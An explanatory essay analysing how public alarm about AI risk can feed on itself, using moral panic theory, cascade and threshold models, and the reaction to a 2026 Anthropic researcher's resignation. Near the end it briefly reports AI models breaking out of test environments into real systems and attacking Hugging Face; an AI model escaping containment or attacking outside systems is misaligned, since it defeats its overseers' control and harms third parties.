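# Public alarm about AI risk: how it feeds on itself, and what it does to policy and the pace of AI

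## What do "panic" and "positive feedback" mean in reactions to AI risk?

Researchers have warned for years that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or wipe out humanity, but most of those warnings reached fairly small audiences. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, with a similar warning that reached 100 million people within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from the rival company OpenAI.

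Coxon's warning may just have been bigger news, or it may have reached people who were already worried and whose worry gave others a reason to worry too.

Alarm means widely expressed fear about AI, whether or not the fear is justified. Some people fear existential risk, meaning that AI causes human extinction or that humans permanently lose control of it. Others fear misuse (such as someone building a biological weapon with an AI's help), losing their jobs, or a nearby data center and its effect on their electricity bills. A person can hold one of these fears and think another is silly, so "fear of AI" is not a single quantity.

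Panic is a more loaded word. It means alarm that is out of proportion to the danger or that drives out deliberation. Outsiders apply the term to people involved in an episode, who hardly ever apply it to themselves while the episode lasts (Garland 2008, *On the concept of moral panic*).

### Moral panic and its five tests

Sociologists have a narrower term, moral panic, for a short, intense, hostile and disproportionate public reaction to a supposed threat. Stanley Cohen gave the idea its standard form in 1972, in a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out the sequence Cohen described. The press presents some group as a threat, in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, experts offer diagnoses, the authorities find some way of coping, and then the trouble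 fades from view or gets worse. Cohen's name for the people who take the blame was "folk devils", and Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, build their own definition around them. In the first edition of that book, in 1994, they gave five criteria:

- Concern: worry about the conduct of some group rises, and polls, news coverage or lobbying show the rise.
- Hostility: people come to treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
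- Consensus: a sizeable part of society, though not necessarily all of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
- Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the reaction erupts suddenly and subsides quickly.

Alarm about AI fits some of these criteria better than others. Hostility fits awkwardly, because the obvious candidates for folk devils are rich companies and their executives, whereas Cohen's were teenagers on scooters. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, describes a similar dispute over bankers after the 2008 crash. Critcher thinks bankers are too well embedded in the existing order to be cast as folk devils for long, while Chris Jenks counts them among the new public enemies. A fear that persists for years fails the volatility test, however exaggerated it may be.

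At least one study has directly tried to detect an AI panic early. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) used software to analyze 2,056 Dutch news articles about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023, and combined the results with repeated surveys of a Dutch panel. They tested whether coverage and public opinion attributed a growing influence on society to ChatGPT and became more negative about it. They found no clear indication of a moral panic. But they measured concern without comparing it with any harm, so even a steep rise would not have shown whether the concern was a panic. Their data also end almost three years before Coxon resigned.

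### Why disproportion is hard to establish

Calling a reaction a panic requires showing that it is out of proportion to the danger, and for familiar dangers one can do this by counting the harm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda borrow the sociologist Barry Glassner's example of "road rage", which once attracted more public concern in the United States than drunk driving, although it killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and drunk driving killed roughly 16,000.

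Some sociologists doubt that even this kind of comparison works, arguing that concern and harm have no common unit. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replies that the same critics contradict themselves by calling the fear of LSD in the 1960s a reasonable response to a real danger, since that judgment also requires comparing the fear with the danger. Likewise, anyone who holds that the danger of AI is unknowable can't consistently call the alarm about it either excessive or fitting.

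Goode's clues that alarm is disproportionate include horror stories that turn out false, rare outcomes cited as typical, words such as "epidemic" and "unprecedented", and bills that suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees. The clues work well for LSD, because researchers later refuted the famous claim that the drug damaged chromosomes. They are weaker for AI. A made-up story about a rogue chatbot counts against whoever spreads it, but people would also use heated language about a danger that really was unprecedented. The clues reflect the quality of the debate more than the size of the danger.

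*Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) attributes a more radical objection to the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, that talk of exaggeration makes no sense because risks lie in the future and nobody can verify them. This seems too strong. Payroll figures and electricity prices will eventually show whether people overestimated the effects of AI on jobs and power bills, and researchers can test whether a given model helps a novice with dangerous biology. The objection is strongest for extinction, which has no past cases to count and would leave nobody to record that the warning was right. In a reply that Cavanagh also reports, Sean Hier argues that risk and moral blame are converging anyway. Coxon, for example, warns of a hazard and also accuses companies of acting irresponsibly.

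Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an article on AI in employment, education and ethics, calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction "clearly exaggerated". It also defines moral panic partly by "disproportionate threat construction", so anyone who uses the label in that sense has already judged the danger to be smaller than people think. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment science), takes nearly the opposite view. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Hubinger's reply that Coxon is correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet, and paddo reports that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the decade at over 10%.

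The same level of public alarm could be much too low if the chance of extinction is 10% and much too high if it is one in a million (a figure picked only for contrast). With about 8 billion people alive, the first chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths and the second to 8,000. Neither probability comes from a record of past events.

Garland also points out that sociologists call an excessive reaction panic and an inappropriate silence denial, but have never developed a category for an appropriate reaction, even though every accusation of panic assumes that one exists. Cohen himself later spoke of "good" moral panics, for instance over environmental damage or crimes by states. According to David and colleagues, Critcher would consider that phrase an oxymoron.

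### Positive feedback and gain

Positive feedback is a process in which a rise in something causes a further rise in it; "positive" doesn't mean good. The sociologist Jock Young described an example in 1971, which Cavanagh quotes. Newspapers stir up indignation about marijuana, which puts pressure on the police, who look harder and arrest more smokers. Arrests soar, even if the number of smokers hasn't changed, and the new figures alarm the press and the public even more.

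Officials can also be part of the loop. According to Critcher's summary of work by Stuart Hall and colleagues, newspapers covering the British "mugging" scare of the early 1970s took their news from officials, put it into everyday language, and then passed their own reactions back to those officials as if they were public opinion.

A small model makes the idea more exact:

concern next period = outside news + gain × concern now

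Outside news is whatever would worry people even if nobody else were worried. Gain is how much new concern each unit of existing concern produces in the next period. If each period is a week, outside news adds 10 units a week, the gain is 0.5, and concern starts from zero, then concern runs 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20. Concern settles when next week's level equals this week's, so concern = news + gain × concern, which rearranges to concern = news/(1 − gain). With a gain of 0.5 that is 10/0.5 = 20, twice what the news alone would produce. With a gain of 0.9 it is 10/0.1 = 100, ten times what the news alone would produce. Concern also takes longer to settle when the gain is higher. It passes nine-tenths of its final level in week 4 with a gain of 0.5 and in week 22 with a gain of 0.9.

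A single shock behaves differently from steady news. If one event produces 100 units of concern and nothing else happens, each week's concern is last week's multiplied by the gain:

| Gain | Effect of steady news, multiplied by | What remains of a shock of 100 after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77 |
| 1 | never settles | 100 |
| 1.1 | never settles | 161 |

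At a gain of exactly 1, a shock never fades, and steady news of 10 units a week raises alarm by 10 units every week without limit. At 1.1, a shock grows by a tenth each week and doubles in a little over seven weeks. Growth like this doesn't last long in the real world, because once nearly everybody who is going to react has reacted, each worried person has fewer people left to alarm, and the gain drops.

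The multiplier is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is just below 1. Moving the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. So a modest change in how readily people pass on their concern could make a large difference to how far a warning travels. If the gain rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the same shock would produce 25 times as much concern, added up over all the weeks that follow. This is one way a familiar warning could suddenly reach a huge audience, though the model is not evidence that this happened to Coxon's.

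Damping is whatever returns concern towards its earlier level, such as boredom, rival news or reassurance. The model represents it as a lower gain. Critcher lists four ways that case studies have found moral panics end: a newer and more dramatic problem displaces the old one, a law resolves the matter (or appears to), the symptoms decline, or counterclaims discredit the people who raised the alarm. The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s ended in the last of these ways. Campaigners had claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared each year, and attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the inflated claims. Most of these forces, including boredom, would also reduce a well-founded fear.

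The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not based on data. Real gain surely changes from week to week and differs between groups such as software engineers and retirees. Alarm can also cause some of the news that the model treats as coming from outside, as when a researcher resigns in public partly because alarm is already high. And a curve of concern over time can't by itself show that there is feedback. If people took a long time to forget a frightening story and didn't influence each other, concern would fade just as slowly as it does with a high gain. Telling slow forgetting from feedback would require observing people becoming worried because others are.

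### Whether alarm reinforces itself and whether it is warranted

Gain describes how concern spreads, while proportion compares the concern with the danger, so knowing one doesn't settle the other. Hubinger and a reader who finds the extinction fear "clearly exaggerated" could agree from the same polls that alarm about AI is reinforcing itself, but disagree completely about whether there is too much of it. Alarm can be self-reinforcing or not, and excessive or not, and older scares include examples of all four combinations.

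Alarm can reinforce itself even when it has no basis. Garland gives the example of the scare over satanic ritual abuse of children in Britain in the early 1990s. He judges the scare to have been entirely delusional, and notes that some people were still in prison because of it in 2008, when he was writing.

Alarm can also be warranted even when it reinforces itself. In the wider outcry over child abuse, each episode added to the significance of the next, but the neglect and violence were real. Garland suggests that an initial panic may have forced the problem onto the political agenda, and that what people then learned about it may be enough to explain the lasting response.

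Some dangers deserve alarm and don't get it. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he set out to write a book debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet. As Garland recounts, Jenkins found a substantial problem that the public had neglected, and in 2001 he published a book trying to raise concern about it. Goode gives the example of the harm that alcohol does to unborn children. That harm was real, but it caused far less outcry than "crack babies" did in the late 1980s. Those were children whose mothers had used crack cocaine while pregnant, and the syndrome attributed to them turned out to be false.

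Examples of the last combination, an unwarranted claim that fails to catch on, are the hardest to find, probably because people forget such claims. Goode and Ben-Yehuda offer one from around 2000, when American officials estimated that traffickers brought 50,000 people into the country each year as slaves. Congress passed a law and paid for a search, but after more than half a dozen years the searchers had found very few victims. The public showed relatively little concern, far less than during the "white slavery" scare of the early twentieth century. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that the practice is extremely rare in the United States. But traffickers hide their victims, so even here, judging the claim disproportionate depends on how strongly one takes the failure to find victims as evidence that there are few.

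## How can alarm feed on itself?

A gain of 0.9 does not explain why one person's worry would make somebody else worry. People may take other people's worry as information about the danger, or they may find that sounding calm has become embarrassing. They may have been worried for years and have been waiting for others to speak up before saying so. Or officials may respond to the worry, and their response may frighten people who had ignored the subject.

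In a cascade, some people's alarm frightens others, who frighten still more. Alarm doesn't feed on itself when a million people read the same alarming fact and each reacts alone. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) make this distinction in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* when they discuss the crash of TWA flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996. They don't call a reaction a cascade, however large it is, if a disaster makes millions of people see a danger independently. A graph of public concern doesn't show which of the two happened, so each mechanism by which alarm feeds on itself has to be identified by some other sign.

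### Copying people who seem to know more

An information cascade happens when people ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, because those choices seem more informative. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that perfectly rational people can do this and end up wrong, even if they don't care about fitting in. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behavior. Each person has a private clue about whether it is worthwhile and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the clues behind those choices.

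Suppose people are judging whether some danger from AI is real. The odds start even, each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

- The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their own clue.
- The second person also ends up following their own clue, because it either agrees with the first person's choice or produces a tie. Onlookers can therefore work out what both clues were.
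- If the first two agree, the third person copies them. Even if the third clue points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one, and the chance that the first two are right is still 70%.
- The fourth person knows that the third would have copied in any case, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth person is in the same position as the third and copies too, as does everybody afterwards.

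If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 0.42 of cases they disagree, and the outcome depends on the next pair. So the crowd eventually settles on the wrong view with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. The chance that ten people go by without a cascade starting is only 0.42⁵, about 1%. Bikhchandani and colleagues break ties with a coin flip, which makes the second person's choice harder to interpret and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

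Copying makes sense for each individual here, since somebody who decides alone is wrong 30% of the time. But if 100 people each voted according to their own clue, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. The cascade leaves nearly all of that knowledge unused, because even a million people could end up convinced on the basis of only two people's clues.

This also makes the crowd's view fragile. In the example, one public report that contradicts the crowd is enough to break the cascade, even if it is only as reliable as one private clue. Anyone whose own clue also goes against the crowd now has two pieces of evidence on each side, and so follows their own clue again. Oat bran may have followed this pattern. Early reports that it lowered cholesterol made it suddenly popular, a contrary study ended the fad, and a later study found that it was moderately effective after all.

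So if an information cascade were behind some wave of alarm about AI, a modest piece of credible contrary evidence should be able to deflate it. Alarm that survives several such reports probably rests on something else. One would also expect to find people acting against their own information. An example would be a researcher whose experiments suggest that a danger is small, but who signs an open letter about it because so many well-informed colleagues have signed. (If she signs to keep their goodwill, that is a different mechanism.)

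The model fits AI alarm only in part. Most people can't inspect a frontier lab's AI systems, so they have good reason to rely on those who can. In the model, if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows, and the whole crowd relies on one clue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, joined Hubinger in backing Coxon's account. The three endorsements could be three further pieces of evidence, or little more than one if the researchers were relying on one another's judgment.

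But people who warn about AI usually give reasons, whereas nobody in the model sees anyone else's evidence. When people can see each other's evidence, enough contrary clues will eventually change the crowd's mind. An exchange of arguments should therefore go wrong less often than a list of signatures. A social media post's view count is less informative than either, since it includes readers who found the warning ridiculous as well as those who found it convincing.

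### When doubt becomes costly to express

Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief gains plausibility and social support because people express it more and more often. This happens partly through the copying already described and partly because people care about their reputations. They claim to share a worry, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win approval or avoid censure.

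The two motives strengthen each other. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who at first thinks the press is overreacting to a local scare. She meets fewer and fewer neighbors who say they agree with her, and starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. If she gives in, the remaining doubters have one fewer ally. She may hide her doubts at first and eventually lose them. Some people adjust what they say before anyone criticizes them. For example, an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may slightly exaggerate the danger to avoid being called weak on the environment later.

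Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such cascades by choosing and publicizing vivid incidents. They can be activists, journalists, companies or officials. Most of them probably believe what they say, partly because they spend their time among others who believe it.

Love Canal is the main example. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and a neighborhood of more than 200 houses was later built around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged not to be threatening. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident alarmed by stories in the local newspaper, went door to door organizing protests. The local health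 department responded with figures from studies that had found no sign of leukemia, but didn't explain what the figures meant. At least one mother took them as confirmation that her children were in danger.

Over the next two years New York State moved out 239 families. Scientists reported high rates of miscarriage and chromosome damage in residents, but later reviews discredited their studies. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but this had little effect. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion for it. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

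This story has clear signs of reputational pressure, since people who questioned the alarming studies risked being called accessories to a cover-up. It is harder to tell how much of the fear came from other people's fear. Kuran and Sunstein rely mainly on Gibbs's own memoirs and a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Neither source can show how many residents would have been frightened anyway once they learned what lay under the school playground.

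Kuran and Sunstein's second example is Alar, a chemical that American growers used on apples. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By the time the EPA announced its first figure, demand for apples had plummeted, and one caller had asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Yet in 1998 two scientists were still arguing that the case against Alar rested on solid science. Kuran and Sunstein reply that disagreement about a particular case challenges the example and not the theory. That seems right, but they chose their cases because they illustrate the theory well, so the examples can't show how often a cascade turns out to be wrong.

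If social pressure were inflating alarm about AI through a reputational cascade, people would sound more worried under their own names than in an anonymous poll. Social pressure could also make people sound less worried in public than they are. Kuran and Sunstein mention people who might privately think global warming is serious but keep quiet because others treat those who say so as fanatics. Something similar may have happened with AI. Lichtenberg says the claim that AI could cause human extinction spent years mostly outside the "Overton window", the range of positions that politicians can safely hold. If people were keeping quiet about AI, then some of the surge in September 2026 came from people saying what they already thought, and expressed alarm rose by more than private fear did.

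#### Remedies, and the complaint that fear isn't an error

Most of the remedies that Kuran and Sunstein propose would slow the official response without stopping anybody from raising an alarm:

- a committee of Congress that ranks risks against each other and has some control over spending
- analysis of costs and benefits before agencies regulate, with outside experts reviewing the evidence
- a public website with the best scientific estimate of each risk, preferably run by a nongovernmental body
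- a stronger White House office for reviewing regulations
- courts willing to strike down rules that would do more harm than good.

They also cautiously favor laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about a product, but they concede that the threat of a lawsuit could silence people who know about real dangers. This would be a major worry for AI, since the people best placed to know about a danger inside a company are often its current or former employees.

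Several of these remedies work best when there is a reasonably firm estimate of the risk. Toxicologists could test Alar's breakdown product by feeding it to mice. Nobody can run a comparable test for human extinction, so a website on the risk would have to show a range from negligible to more than 10%. Kuran and Sunstein do want their site to set out disputes among scientists, but a range that wide would reassure hardly anyone.

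A more basic objection is that their account treats ordinary people's fears as mistakes for experts to correct. Some researchers say experts and the public have "rival rationalities". On this view, experts mostly count deaths, while other people also care about who imposed the risk, who profits from it and whether anyone asked for their consent. A resident of Love Canal could accept every test result and still object to living beside a company's chemical waste.

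Kuran and Sunstein agree that such values should influence policy, but answer that a seemingly richer way of judging risk often rests on distorted information, and that only evidence can show how often. This answer is fair, but they don't follow it very far. Their verdict on Love Canal depends almost entirely on whether anybody fell ill and how many lives the money could have saved elsewhere. The objection matters for AI because some of the anger is about consent. Somebody who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand may still deny that a few companies have the right to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

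### Waiting for company

People may also hold back because nobody wants to be among the first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A threshold can reflect fear of punishment, shyness, a demanding job or anything else that affects what a person stands to gain or lose by acting.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the crowd has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person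 still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

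r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The example with the square may look contrived, since everything depends on one person. But the same thing happens when thresholds follow an ordinary bell curve. Take a large crowd with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 12 percentage points. The formula then stops with about 4% of the crowd taking part. Raise the standard deviation to 13 points, with the average unchanged, and everybody joins. They don't join at an even pace, either. After eight rounds only about 16% have joined, and four rounds later practically all of them have.

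Two nearly identical warnings can get very different reactions, even if the audience has hardly changed. Lichtenberg counts at least four safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs between 2023 and Coxon's resignation, with similar content but much less reach. On a threshold account, a handful of people could account for the difference, such as the colleagues who endorsed Coxon early and by name. Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer what individuals think from what a crowd does, so the bigger reaction in September doesn't by itself show that people had become much more afraid.

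It also doesn't show that they hadn't. Lichtenberg's other explanation is that opposition to data centers had become a majority view in early 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. In Granovetter's terms, this would mean lower thresholds across much of the population. His model takes thresholds as given, so it doesn't explain why they change. Macy and Evtushenko, in a later re-examination of threshold models, credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. The average still matters, and the dispute over Coxon is partly about whether the average or the distribution had changed.

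To test the threshold account, a researcher would need to know the order in which people joined and how many earlier joiners each person could see. An open letter with dated signatures would be better evidence than a view count. The researcher could also ask employees at a lab how many colleagues would have to sign before they did. If nearly everybody answered "none", thresholds couldn't explain much. In the simple version of the model, nobody leaves after joining, so it can describe how alarm starts but not how it fades.

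### Why some risks travel further than others

The mechanisms described so far would work equally well for a scare about apples and a scare about AI. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that technical experts rate as fairly minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their framework, signals about a danger pass through "stations", including the scientist who communicates the assessment, the news media, cultural groups and networks of acquaintances, and each station can strengthen or weaken the signal. People then act on the signal they receive, and their actions have further consequences. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, calls these consequences ripple effects because they can spread far beyond the original event. One ripple effect of the Alar scare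 was that apple growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) study how messages about risk change as people pass them along a chain. They describe an earlier experiment of this type by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which the perceived risk grew as a message about a controversial topic went from person to person. This is fairly direct evidence that retelling can amplify perceived risk, at least in a laboratory where participants have little else to go on.

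The strength of a signal depends partly on the hazard. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized studies in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as how new or controllable each seemed. The ratings mostly varied along two dimensions, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in how it distributes risks and benefits. It scores high on the unknown factor if they see it as new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects, and poorly understood by science. Ordinary people wanted stricter regulation of hazards with higher dread scores, whereas experts' ratings of risk mostly followed expected deaths per year.

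Slovic also explained why a small accident can have large consequences. An accident has what he called signal value, the degree to which people take it as a sign of worse things to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but many people took it as a sign that the technology was out of control.

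The risk of extinction from AI seems to belong near the top on both of Slovic's dimensions. The imagined harm is fatal, uncontrollable and shared by everybody, while a few companies collect most of the profits. The technology is new, its workings are hard to observe, the worst effects lie in the future, and experts disagree. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment could therefore have a high signal value even if it does no damage. Higher electricity bills near a data center don't fit this pattern, since they are familiar and far from fatal. This placement comes from comparing AI with Slovic's list, and confirming it would require asking people to rate AI alongside other hazards.

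Dread may also make people less sensitive to probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment on a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. People were willing to pay about the same to remove the risk when it was ten times larger. In a second experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. If fear of extinction works the same way, persuading people that the chance is 1% instead of 10% might do very little to calm them, even though the lower chance means 90% fewer expected deaths. The strength of the public's fear would also be a poor guide to how probable people think the danger is.

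The amplification framework is hard to refute, which is a serious weakness. Any station can amplify or weaken a signal, so the framework fits almost any outcome, whether people become alarmed or stay calm. Slovic's two dimensions help because they predict which hazards people will find most alarming. But AI must have been about as dreadful and unfamiliar in February 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned with a warning that the world was in peril, as it was in September, when Coxon did. The two dimensions therefore can't explain why one warning spread so much further than the other.

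The word "amplification" also implies an original signal of the correct strength, which in this framework is the experts' assessment. That is a workable standard for low-level radiation, but not for extinction from AI, because the experts disagree too much about the risk.

### When the official response is itself alarming

In August 1978 New York's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency at Love Canal and sought to temporarily move 25 pregnant women and children under two out of the area. He presumably meant to protect the most vulnerable residents first. But Lois Gibbs, a resident, took the plan as a sign that everyone might be in danger, and asked him what the dump would do to everybody else if it could hurt pregnant women and babies.

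Her reasoning made sense. Officials often have information that residents lack, and moving people costs money, so a decision to move anybody is some evidence that officials have found something. But they may be responding to the alarm itself. The governor of New York was in a close race for re-election that summer. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that, after the TWA crash, the relevant officials didn't believe in a terrorist attack but treated the claims as serious in public, because denying them would have seemed callous. Within 45 days, a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism. Anyone who took those safeguards as a sign that terrorists had brought down the plane was treating the public's fear as new evidence.

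A new law can keep this going. Kuran and Sunstein describe a common pattern in which a campaign group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. The resulting law then gives the group new occasions for alarm. As with the marijuana arrests, a rule that made AI companies report accidents would probably put more of them in the news even if no more were happening. (It might also be the only way to find out whether accidents were becoming more common.)

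Reassurance can also raise alarm. Kuran and Sunstein note that when a chemical industry spokesperson denies a danger, some listeners suspect a cover-up and become more worried. But a theory in which both action and denial can raise alarm risks becoming as hard to refute as the amplification framework. Researchers can test it by comparing people who hear about an official response with similar people who hear only the original warning. If the first group isn't more worried than the second, the official response isn't adding to alarm.

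Politicians responded to Coxon quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. A conservative voter who had dismissed the warning might have reconsidered after hearing Cruz, or might have decided that he was chasing headlines.

### The whole loop, link by link

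In rough outline, the loop starts when somebody issues a warning or an AI system does something alarming, and journalists and social media users pass the story on. Some readers become worried, and some of them say so. This convinces a few others, quiets some doubters, and encourages people who hadn't wanted to speak up alone. Politicians notice and respond, and reporters cover the response. Some people take the response as evidence that the danger is real, so the audience for the next warning is readier to believe it.

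The evidence for the separate links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence from other risks | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage makes people more worried | Mostly case studies, such as Alar | Measured for ChatGPT in 2023: Dubèl and colleagues found no effect of news exposure on its perceived impact on society |
| One person's worry raises another's | Measured in chain experiments, which Jagiello and Hills describe | Assumed |
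| Doubters keep quiet to protect their reputations | Reported at Love Canal | Assumed |
| People speak up once enough others have | Worked out in theory by Granovetter | Assumed; the reaction to Coxon is consistent with it |
| Politicians respond to expressed alarm | Case studies, such as Superfund | Timing observed after Coxon's warning; cause inferred |
| People treat the response as evidence of danger | Reported at Love Canal | Assumed |

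The Dutch result in the first row deserves weight because Dubèl and colleagues matched people's reported news exposure to the content of the coverage, which the case studies don't do. Their participants quickly learned that ChatGPT existed, but those who saw more coverage of its effects didn't come to expect larger ones. But the survey covered the chatbot's influence on society, not extinction, and a null result from 2023 may not hold for the much more dramatic news of 2026.

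One weak link can greatly weaken a feedback loop, because the gains of its links multiply. If a loop has four links and each passes on 80% of a change in concern, its overall gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, and a shock fades quickly. If one of the four passes on nothing, the loop's gain is zero, however strong the other three are. Alarm can still spread by other routes, such as from friend to friend, and the gains of separate routes add up. So a finding that news coverage has no effect on worry would rule out the loop that runs through the news, but not the others.

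## Which warnings about AI spread between 2023 and 2026, and why?

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the letter. Roose (2023) notes in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading labs signed it.

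The next warnings came from people closer to the labs. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

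Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The center first showed it to a few famous experts, including Hinton, and employees at several labs signed later. That order fits the idea that people are more willing to speak up after others have, although nobody knows how many of the employees would have signed without Hinton. All three warnings of 2023 spread mainly through newspapers and lists of signatures, so no single number measures their reach.

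### Resignations on X, 2024 to early 2026

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post drew 6.1 million views. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the same month. The company's board had briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the affair as a corporate drama.

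Mrinank Sharma's letter resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. It was an unlikely letter to spread so widely, since it ran to two pages with footnotes and treated AI as only one of several "interconnected crises". Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI within a week, but their complaints differed. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) described the departures as a sign of tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue.

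Manthorpe (2026) observed in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* that people often take a researcher's departure itself as a signal. Yet several departures in one week produced a much smaller reaction than Jacob Coxon's did seven months later.

### The week of September 8, 2026

Fortune reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about recursive self-improvement, the process of AI models building improved versions of themselves. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pachocki called this process risky and favored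 binding rules that might slow every company down.

Early on Tuesday, September 8, news spread on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had made a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026). Coxon posted his thread just after 5 p.m. California time. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon was criticizing the labs' safety work as unable to withstand the pressure to race, not calling it fake.

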